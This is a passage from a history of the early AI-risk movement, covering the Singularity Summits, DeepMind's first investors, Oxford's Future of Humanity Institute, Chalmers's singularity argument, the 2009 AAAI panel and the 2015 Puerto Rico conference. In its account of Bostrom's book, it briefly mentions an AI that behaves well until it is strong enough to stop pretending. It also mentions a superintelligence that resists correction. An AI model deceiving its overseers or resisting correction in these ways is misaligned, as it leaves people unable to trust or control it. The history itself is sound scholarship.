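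The most recent history is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to the summary of it in *Book Review*, on the newsletter Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

These accounts are consistent, and they suggest that the lecture mattered less than the introductions. The Summit gave two people from London a reason to be in San Francisco, and a place on its programme made Hassabis look less like a stranger with an improbable plan, though Legg might have asked Yudkowsky for the same favour by email.

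Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the first £2 million that the company, DeepMind, raised. This was ten times what Thiel is known to have given the Singularity Institute in 2006 and 2007 combined. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for at least $600 million. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000 per cent, which would have turned £1.4 million into about £70 million. *Book review*, a different discussion of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, reports that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

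Hassabis could probably have found funding without the Summit if he had started DeepMind two years later. In 2010 the company needed money from one of the very few rich people who already believed in AGI. At the end of 2012, after neural networks had become strikingly better at recognising objects, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy it.

Hassabis also met Elon Musk through Thiel's circle, at a conference that Thiel's investment fund ran about two years after the Summit. Over lunch, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape the dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there. Musk had not considered this, and he soon invested in DeepMind.

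### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build the calling service Skype, became another important donor. He came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. He first appears on the Summit programme in 2011, with a talk on the interests of the individual, society and the universe, and he spoke again in 2012.

People sometimes describe Tallinn and Thiel as DeepMind's original backers. Tallinn corrected this in an online comment, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He took no part in the first round, but his fund invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, worth roughly $6 million at the price Google paid. The Summits gave Tallinn a platform, but they do not seem to have recruited him. He later helped pay for the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico.

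### Why a meeting about risk helped to finance AI

An institute worried about superintelligence introduced its main donor to people who hoped to build one. This happened partly because people who fear AGI and people who invest in it both have to believe that somebody can build it. In 2010 most AI researchers and nearly all investors thought the idea fanciful. The Summits brought together the few who did not, whatever they intended to do about it.

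In his talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline, so it made sense for him to support both the institute and DeepMind.

The institute itself still hoped to build a safe AI before anyone less careful built a dangerous one. Bailey left the 2007 Summit persuaded. He wrote that nobody could permanently stop people from creating dangerous AI in secret, so everyone should hope that the institute created a friendly one first. A company could use the same argument. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed that their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. "I don't see this as a contradictory position," Suleyman told them, because the aim was to reduce the harms without giving up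 the benefits.

There is some evidence that DeepMind's founders meant it. When they sold the company, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money than Google did but would not accept these conditions, and they turned it down. But the board did not meet until August 2015, by which time Google owned the company outright.

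The argument's weakness is that it can justify any number of careful builders, each of whom adds to the competition that makes care difficult. Vinge would have recognised this problem from his 1993 paper. Musk was unhappy about losing DeepMind to Google and distrusted the optimism of Google's co-founder Larry Page, so he helped start OpenAI in 2015. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI over its commercial direction founded Anthropic.

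### The conferences for people who wanted to build AGI

The Summits had a smaller, more technical counterpart in the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which grew out of a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and first met at the University of Memphis in 2008. These meetings were for researchers who wanted to build AGI and thought mainstream AI had settled for narrow tasks. They published proceedings, and a peer-reviewed journal followed in 2009. The main American association of AI researchers sponsored several of the early conferences. AGI researchers therefore had some of the outward signs of a field while the Singularity Institute had still published few refereed papers.

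The two groups overlapped heavily. Ben Goertzel, who helped run the AGI conferences, was the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007 and spoke at four Summits in a row. His 2007 talk was called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". Kurzweil sponsored several of the AGI meetings. Yudkowsky published a paper on Friendly AI in the proceedings of the 2011 conference, which Google hosted at its headquarters. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored the 2012 conference in Oxford.

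People worried about AI found an audience at the technical conferences that accepted their premise and could judge their arguments. The Summits were a better place to meet journalists and investors. Neither did much to persuade the larger number of AI researchers who thought AGI was too remote to discuss.

### What critics disliked, and why the institute stopped

The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first Summit a "coming-out party" for transhumanism, which was not a helpful reputation for an aspiring research institute. One complaint from the other side, in Fight Aging!, was that even in Silicon Valley the speakers with the "most reactionary views" had received the loudest applause in 2006. A critic for The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, went to the 2009 Summit expecting grand moral claims and found dry lectures with slides. The critic added that many people seemed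 most excited during the breaks. This was a criticism, but conversation during breaks is one of the main advantages a conference has over a recording.

The mood remained hopeful. At a later Summit, Mic's *Human Immortality* found "a striking aura of exuberance" and a certainty that the future would be radically different and better. Kurzweil predicted that people and AI would merge and so would not come into conflict. An audience that believed this had little reason to pay for research on controlling machines.

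*SIAI*, written by an amateur accountant, argues that the publicity was still worth having because media coverage made strange ideas more familiar, which would make experts who had feared ridicule more willing to work on them. That is plausible, but the paper's evidence consists of attendance figures and press articles, and it acknowledges that a conference's achievements are difficult to measure. Publicity could also have put experts off if it led them to associate the dangers of AI with immortality and brain uploading.

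By 2012 the institute's leaders wanted to look more like researchers. They had published their first strategic plan, and by March they had more peer-reviewed work due out that year than the institute had published in the previous eleven years. In December they sold the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute name and web address, to Singularity University, a futurist training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the new name reflected its focus on AI research rather than broader technological futurism.

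## How did universities and AI researchers respond before 2014?

The Singularity Institute invited professors to speak at its conferences, but Nick Bostrom wanted to pursue the same concern from inside a university. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, initially for three years, to study the largest questions about humanity's future. Over the next decade, several philosophers began studying superintelligence. A group of leading AI researchers also discussed it at their own meeting in 2009 and mostly concluded that the public needed reassurance.

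### A futurist institute at Oxford

Sandberg (2024), who worked at the institute he describes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, finds it surprising that it ever started. He writes that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and the institute's subject had none of these. The first money came from James Martin, a writer on technology who thought the twenty-first century would make or break humanity. The Oxford school that Martin had endowed gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. The school supplied about 60 per cent of the institute's funding up to 2016, and the insurance company Amlin and a few private donors provided the rest. Although the institute carried Oxford's name, it depended on a rich man's interest in the future, much as the Singularity Institute did.

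In its early years the institute employed only three researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. The European Union funded their first large project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Sandberg says they did the work the grant required but kept some time for the questions they cared about. Faculty members sat on the appointment panels, so new recruits had to make sense to people with no special interest in human extinction. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, though AI was not yet a core part of its research.

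The institute kept working with old friends. Robin Hanson became a research associate, and in November 2006 the institute started Overcoming Bias, the blog on which Yudkowsky wrote his essays. Yudkowsky also spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. AI was only one of several topics there, which probably made concern about it easier to accept. Most people who doubted that machines could threaten humanity accepted that pandemics and nuclear weapons could, and the programme treated all of these as examples of one problem.

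The Winter Intelligence conference of January 2011 was the institute's first to focus on AI. Demis Hassabis spoke there about five months after his trip to the Singularity Summit, and participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book on superintelligence. A second conference followed in December 2012, alongside the annual meeting of the AGI researchers. In September 2013 the institute hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote. According to Sandberg, many AI practitioners still doubted that AI safety had any real science in it, and the institute's staff responded by publishing at AI conferences.

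Being part of the university eventually became a burden for the institute. Sandberg describes a joke unit of administrative effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into the institute's account. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, but much of it remained unspent because the faculty restricted hiring. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames bureaucracy, but he was not a neutral observer, and the faculty might give a different account.

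### Chalmers puts the argument into premises

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers was already famous for his work on consciousness when he published a long paper on the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) says that an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit spurred him to think further about the subject. This is the clearest case of a Summit leading to academic work, though the Summit mainly gave him an occasion and a deadline to pursue an existing interest. He had been interested since his student days in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory in the early 1990s, and had come across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

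Chalmers thought that the idea's speculative flavour might explain why academics had resisted it, and he tried to state it so that opponents would have to say exactly what they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

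1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++, or superintelligence, within a few centuries.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

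His main argument for the first premise was that if the brain is a machine and people can eventually imitate it closely enough, the imitation will be an AI. For the second, he argued that engineers would probably create AI by a method they could extend, such as machine learning. The third rests on what he called a proportionality thesis, a premise missing from Good's famous passage. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

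The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that each improvement might be exponentially smaller than the last, in which case intelligence would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as an increase of at least some fixed amount, δ, so after n steps intelligence would have risen by at least n × δ, which has no upper limit. This definition rules out shrinking steps, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine can always take another step of the required size. Chalmers accepted that critics could still dispute this, so a version of McDermott's objection remains.

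Chalmers also connected the subject to an old philosophical dispute. David Hume thought a perfectly rational being could want anything, whereas Immanuel Kant thought a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might also produce a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had taken opposite sides of much the same question in Hanson's 1998 symposium, but now philosophers who had never heard of the extropians could see why a familiar problem might have practical consequences.

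The paper also brought the futurists' own writings into the academic record. In a footnote on how to give machines good values, Chalmers recommended the Singularity Institute's web document *Creating Friendly AI*, saying it treated most of the issues in much more depth than he did.

### The replies

Another conference led to the replies. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls that Chalmers lectured on the singularity at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, and that the two of them discussed a special journal issue at a party after the conference. They received enough commentaries to fill two issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

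In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers sorted the 26 articles by attitude. About four described a singularity as likely, about eleven were sympathetic to the idea, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it outright. He also listed the authors by profession. Combining the two lists shows that six of the eight AI researchers were favourable or sympathetic, compared with five of the nine philosophers.

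The symposium showed that people from the futurist circle and established academics could argue in the same journal, under the same rules. It did not show that AI researchers in general had been persuaded, because the editor had invited many of the contributors, and the favourable AI researchers included Ray Kurzweil and Ben Goertzel, who had been promoting the subject for years. Bostrom and Hanson also contributed.

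Chalmers found that only three of the seven critics who rejected the singularity completely had engaged with his premises in detail. McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people should worry about other things, such as environmental catastrophe or society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, while thousands could still think about the internet and millions about the environment.

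### Cambridge and *Superintelligence*

The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype programmer Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Nine years earlier, Rees had placed people who predicted the singularity on the visionary fringe. The centre's first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the administrator of Bostrom's institute.

Price and Tallinn set out their case for a general audience in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence*. They listed tasks at which machines had overtaken people, including chess, trivia games and financial trading, and compared machine ability to a steeply rising curve that must eventually cross the flat line of human ability. The comparison depends on the assumption that success at many separate tasks adds up to progress towards general intelligence, which many AI researchers doubted.

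In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. Sandberg recalls that the chapter on AI kept growing because the problem turned out to be much deeper than Bostrom had expected. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014 and became a bestseller. The book developed Bostrom's point from 1998 about intelligence and goals, and Stephen Omohundro's from the 2007 Summit about machines' tendency to acquire resources. Bostrom also warned that a machine might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Much of the book examines ways to limit what such a machine can do or to give it better goals, and the weaknesses of each.

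Bostrom had already tried to persuade other academics before his institute existed. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he replied to five commentators in the journal *Futures* and defended his claim that machines had a substantial chance of outsmarting humans within fifty years.

Oxford gave Nick Bostrom about five years to work on the argument, a study group to discuss drafts, and conferences where AI researchers could criticise the manuscript, none of which a mailing list or a single article could provide. It also gave him a title that journalists found useful. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) credits much of the media excitement that year to "Oxford professor Nick Bostrom" and to comments by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

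### Machine ethics, the neighbouring subject

Some academics were studying how machines ought to behave years before *Superintelligence* was published. *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview with the machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, cites a paper from 2000 on artificial moral agents. In 2005, the main American association of AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held a symposium on machine ethics. *Machine ethics*, an old encyclopedia entry, traces the Andersons' essay collection, also called *Machine Ethics*, to that meeting. The entry also describes *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in 2009.

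Machine ethicists and futurists might have been allies, but they seldom cited each other, partly because they had different machines in mind. Machine ethicists mostly wrote about systems more independent than those of their day but less capable than people. Engineers could improve such systems gradually while society corrected the systems' mistakes. The futurists worried about a machine that could outwit everyone trying to correct it. A method for helping a robot weigh its duties to a patient seemed of little use against that danger, and theories about superintelligence didn't help machine ethicists program their robots.

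They also disagreed about the goal. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided. He wanted a new science of safety engineering that would develop systems able to prove they would remain safe even while improving themselves. He told MIRI that machine ethics aimed to build an artificial ethicist, and he was particularly uneasy about such a machine making life-and-death decisions.

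This disagreement was partly about labels. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed machines that maximise what humans value, which requires somebody to work out what that is. Joshua Fox was affiliated with the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser and Helm also wrote for the institute, but in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) they used the label "machine ethics", which Yampolskiy and Fox rejected. They argued that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommended theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

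Citation habits then kept the two groups apart. *AI risk bibliography draft*, a reading list on the forum LessWrong, openly leaves out most machine ethics work that doesn't discuss AI as an existential risk. A newcomer who relied on that list would have thought the field smaller and more isolated than it was. Chalmers cited work from both groups, though he belonged to neither.

### The AI researchers' own panel

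In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the AAAI, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz told the New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that he did so because he felt AI researchers would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people who were very concerned about intelligent machines. The AAAI cited Good and Vinge in its description of the panel's task and promised a response to concerns about the loss of human control.

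The panel had 25 members, including the two chairs, and divided its work among three subgroups:

- **Pace, concerns, control and guidelines**, under David McAllester.
- **The nature and timing of potentially disruptive advances**, under Milind Tambe.
- **Ethical and legal challenges**, under David Waltz.

After several months of discussion by telephone and email, nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering there in 1975. The nineteen were Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Horvitz, McAllester, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Selman, Diana Spears, Tambe, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso, Waltz and Michael Wellman. The other six members were Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth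 and Peter Stone.

The panel included some of the best-known AI researchers, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute. One panelist, Thrun, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the panel's results that August. The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on shorter-term problems.

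But the members also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems might behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. People worried about superintelligence could have welcomed both proposals.

Most of the remaining findings concerned nearer-term problems. The panel discussed privacy, legal liability for a machine's mistakes, and machines that display emotions they do not have. It gave particular attention to criminals, who might use AI to learn about their victims and then act in secret. *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009) describes, for example, a virus that silently watches a person's phone and then impersonates its owner. Most of the researchers thought they could build such a virus themselves.

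### Was this boundary work or a fair reading of the evidence?

In 2009, AI researchers had good reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion was near. Campbell reports that most members were sceptical because no existing project seemed likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Dietterich pointed out that much AI research aimed to produce "idiot-savants", programs that did one narrow task well. Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. The biologists of 1975, by contrast, had met because their techniques were advancing very quickly.

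The proposal to reassure the public is harder to defend. The panel unanimously agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, but members' estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. The lowest estimate was within the working lives of their own students. A group this divided needed an argument that such machines would be controllable whenever they came to be confident that people would stay in control. Horvitz and Selman mentioned a rationale for the scientists' comfort but did not state it. They also left out the estimates and described the subgroup on timing as one on "shorter-term challenges".

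Horvitz and Selman's response shows clear signs of boundary work in Gieryn's sense. They grouped futurists with science-fiction authors and contrasted both with the panel of experts. Horvitz told the New York Times that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resonated in some ways with the Rapture, the same comparison Rees had made. Horvitz may also have wanted to protect research from interference, since he later worried that anxiety about losing control might slow or even shut down important AI work.

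So the panel's forecast was a fair reading of the evidence, but its plan for the public was boundary work that went beyond the evidence. The members were also less united than the word "overall" in the summary suggests. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that proposed the reassurance, thought computers might start improving themselves in a chain reaction within a couple of decades, and certainly would eventually. He said so to a fellow computer scientist, Fortnow (2009), in a blog post called *The Singularity*. Fortnow disagreed because he believed that people think in ways no computer ever can.

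A reader later emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had made any progress in sharing its reasons. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought an AI chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed", and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." His reply, which the reader published with McAllester's permission, gave no reasons for comfort. Horvitz compared the idea that his virtual receptionist could lead to a machine that takes over the world to a kite evolving into a 747, but admitted in an interview that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity.

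The panel's attempt at reassurance did not go well. The New York Times ran the story on its front page under a headline about worried scientists. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), Bill Hibbard complained that the panel was playing down a real danger. He counted Kurzweil among the other calming voices, although Horvitz and Selman had used Kurzweil as their example of a radical.

The full report had still not appeared when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted their summary in an academic book on the singularity. In a response in the same book, the AI researcher Itamar Arel wrote that the panel's views reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and that one might come in the not so distant future. He mentioned deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as a promising approach. He wrote that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake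 of epic proportions". Vinge, in a milder response, agreed with several of the panel's points and thought that nobody needed to struggle to draw attention to the singularity, because more and more people would work on it anyway, mostly for happy reasons.

The meeting changed at least one participant's thinking, though not about superintelligence. Mitchell told the New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and left wanting to speak out about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

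Horvitz concluded that many of his 2009 panel's questions needed much more time. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, describes proposing a century of regular studies to Stanford University early that year. Stanford accepted the plan in June. His list of eighteen possible topics includes the loss of control of AI systems. The 2009 panel had wanted to explain to outsiders why this was unlikely. Horvitz now asked whether it was possible, how it might happen, and what kind of research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence.

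## What happened at the Puerto Rico conference of 2015?

Until 2015, leading AI researchers and the people who feared superintelligence mostly held separate meetings. On the first weekend of that January, the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brought the two groups together in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel that wanted to reassure the public, spoke about an intelligence explosion in the same session as Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. Ten days after the conference ended, Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial.

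### A new institute with well-known organisers

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014 with four others, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. They were Jaan Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. None of them had a reputation in AI research, and almost everyone who worked for the institute was a volunteer.

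The Future of Life Institute relied on the reputations of established AI researchers. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of eleven, nine of whom worked in AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had written the standard textbook, and Eric Horvitz and Selman had chaired the 2009 panel. The other AI researchers were the three founders of DeepMind, Francesca Rossi, who was president of the main international AI conference, and the roboticist Murray Shanahan. The remaining two members were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not on the committee, so a researcher who received an invitation would have seen mostly colleagues' names.

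Tallinn paid for the whole conference. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 79 participants and puts conferences, mainly this one, at 5 per cent of the year's $2.9 million spending. That is roughly $145,000, or about $1,800 per participant.

The organisers kept the meeting secret until it was over and admitted no journalists. They also applied the Chatham House rule, which they took to mean that nobody's talk or remarks would be shared without that person's permission. Thirteen of the seventeen speakers later released their slides. Musk and Demis Hassabis were among the four who did not, though they may not have used any.

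Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", a phrase the study-guide publisher SuperSummary quotes from his book. He hoped people would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start right away.

### Why the intelligence explosion came late in the programme

The programme had five sessions of three hours each. On Saturday morning four speakers introduced the main themes: Ryan Calo on law, Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future. Each theme then had its own session:

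1. **Saturday afternoon, economics.** Andrew McAfee, James Manyika and Michael Osborne discussed how to gain the economic benefits of AI while limiting the harm to workers.
2. **Sunday morning, human-level AI.** Hassabis, Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious and Tom Mitchell, a member of the 2009 panel, discussed whether it would come, when and by what method.
3. **Sunday afternoon, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"** Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks. Shane Legg, Shanahan, Vernor Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the panel discussion.
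4. **Monday morning, law and ethics.** The questions included who should be liable when a self-driving car kills somebody, and how the law should treat autonomous weapons.

This order had some advantages for the organisers. Nobody risks ridicule by discussing jobs, so the participants could get used to each other on Saturday before anyone had to take a position on superintelligence. Sunday morning's programme explicitly postponed questions about machines' goals and ethics until four o'clock, so an AI researcher could say when human-level AI might arrive without also saying whether it would be dangerous. Anyone who had given a date within a few decades would then have found it harder to dismiss the afternoon's subject as science fiction.

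That is an inference from the timetable, since no one has published an account of the discussions. The organisers may simply have wanted to put the most exciting session just before the Sunday banquet. They set aside four and a half hours over the two days for "free play" and small-group discussions on the beach.

Selman's slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, are the best surviving evidence of how opinion had changed. He recalled that the 2009 panel had called for careful study but had seen no great urgency, and that its members had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed it mainly to technical progress, as machine perception was finally starting to work. Selman was one of the organisers, and he gave this explanation before the conference could have had any effect.

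### Who took part

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet for the conference, contains biographies of 77 people. The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, 72 of whom are also in the booklet, so the two lists name 84 people in total. The table covers only the 77 with biographies and puts each person in one group, based on the main work their biography describes. Founders and staff of organisations concerned with the long-term future count as futurists and risk researchers whatever their other jobs, except for Tallinn, who counts as a funder.

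| Background in January 2015 | People | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists and risk researchers | 22 | 29% | Bostrom, Vinge, Yudkowsky |
| AI academics, including students | 18 | 23% | Russell, Selman, Sutton |
| Technology companies | 17 | 22% | Hassabis, Legg, Ilya Sutskever |
| Economists and lawyers | 7 | 9% | Brynjolfsson, Calo |
| Other academics | 7 | 9% | Joshua Greene (psychology), Wendell Wallach (ethics) |
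| Funders and investors | 6 | 8% | Musk, Tallinn |

Some of these decisions could have gone the other way. Robin Hanson counts as an economist because he taught economics, though he had been arguing about the singularity since the 1990s. Three of the students among the AI academics, Nick Hay, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, already had ties to the Singularity Institute or its successor, MIRI. Counting all four as futurists or risk researchers would bring that group to 26, about a third of the total. It would still be smaller than the combined group of academics and company staff, which would have 32.

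Google was especially well represented. Eleven of the 77 attendees worked for it or its subsidiary DeepMind, about as many as came from Bostrom's institute and MIRI together.

The booklet and the membership list in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* show that five of the 25 members of the 2009 panel attended: Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman. A sixth member, Horvitz, helped to organise the conference but appears on neither list of participants. These six are too few to show that the panel had changed its mind, but they included both of its chairs, and Dietterich was by then president of the AAAI.

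Bostrom, Hanson, Vinge and Yudkowsky, who had all taken part in Hanson's written symposium in 1998, also attended. Their arguments had once circulated mainly on a mailing list, but Google's general counsel was also at this conference.

### People who already belonged to both circles

The two sides already had some connections. Hay had worked with Yudkowsky before becoming Russell's doctoral student at Berkeley. He researched how a system should decide what to compute next, and his biography mentions a longstanding interest in machines that reliably learn to share human values. According to The Org's *Nick Hay*, he later worked at Vicarious, whose founders, Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, both took part in the conference. Phoenix had worked at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and the booklet lists two more people from the firm.

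Other participants had made similar moves. Laurent Orseau won prizes at the AGI conferences of 2011 and 2012 and joined DeepMind in September 2014. János Kramár, one of the local organisers, had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute in 2010. The institute's former director, Michael Vassar, had since started a medical research company with Tallinn.

The institute needed technical criticism, and the graduate students could offer it. An online discussion about its lack of rigour, from its last years under the old name, opens with the complaint that essentially no academics believed it produced high-quality research. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, wrote there that an hour each with Christiano and Bostrom would help his strategic thinking more than four hours explaining it to the public. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Steinhardt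 told Muehlhauser that he was less convinced than MIRI that engineers had to build safety in from the ground up. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also took part in that conversation.

Several participants became much more influential afterwards. Sutskever, a research scientist at Google in January 2015, co-founded OpenAI with Musk that December and started the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. AI Watch, a database of people in the field, links him to ten organisations. Russell became the faculty director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and describes its work on the problem of control in *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020). CHAI's *Our People* also lists Selman. Rossi became president of the AAAI and led its report on the future of AI research, according to AIhub's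 *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

The conference deserves little credit for most of these careers. Sutskever already had a reputation in deep learning, and Christiano was already thinking about how to control AI. The participants also came to disagree with each other. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems in 2023, Hassabis refused to sign. According to a passage from a book about him, quoted in *williamkiely's shortform*, he refused because he thought such a pause would not help.

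### The open letter, the research priorities and Musk's money

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter soon after the conference, with a document on research priorities attached. According to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the institute, wrote the first drafts of both. The letter asked in mild terms for research on making AI robust and beneficial. It soon had more than 5,000 signatures, and about 8,600 by the end of the year. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

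Signing the letter took little effort, and a researcher could do it without believing in an intelligence explosion or planning to do any of the research. But while the 2009 panel had wanted scientists to tell the public why they were comfortable, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, were now saying publicly that there was work to do, and a student could show the list of their names to a doubtful supervisor.

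The priorities document gave them some idea of what that work might be. In its published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the authors offer many examples in economics, law and computer science. They divide the technical problems into four kinds:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal specification.
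- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets its specification does not also do things nobody wanted.
- **Security:** preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** making sure that people can still correct the system once it is running.

An engineer working on aircraft software would recognise all four. They also cover most of what worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A superintelligence that pursues a badly chosen goal is an extreme failure of validity, and one that resists correction is a failure of control. A specialist in software verification and a researcher at MIRI could therefore apply for money from the same programme without first agreeing about how powerful machines would become.

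Musk's donation followed on 15 January. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Robohub published as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* says this widespread agreement moved him to donate.

Before the conference, Musk had already invested in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him about superintelligent machines, and he was an adviser to CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped to found (CSER, 2015). So the letter probably did less to persuade him than to widen the choice of research he could fund. A year earlier, a wealthy donor who wanted to support research on the danger had only a few small organisations to choose from. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of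 MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's $10 million would have paid for both for five years. The conference gave him a way to spend most of it on mainstream researchers.

### Who received the first grants

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $105 million. The plan was to spend $6 million of Musk's gift in the first round, at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy thought that amount would leave good proposals unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, had taken the subject more seriously since the conference.

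On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced 37 grants. It gave the total as $7.1 million in its annual report but as $6.5 million in its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The individual amounts in the annual report add up to about $6.70 million.

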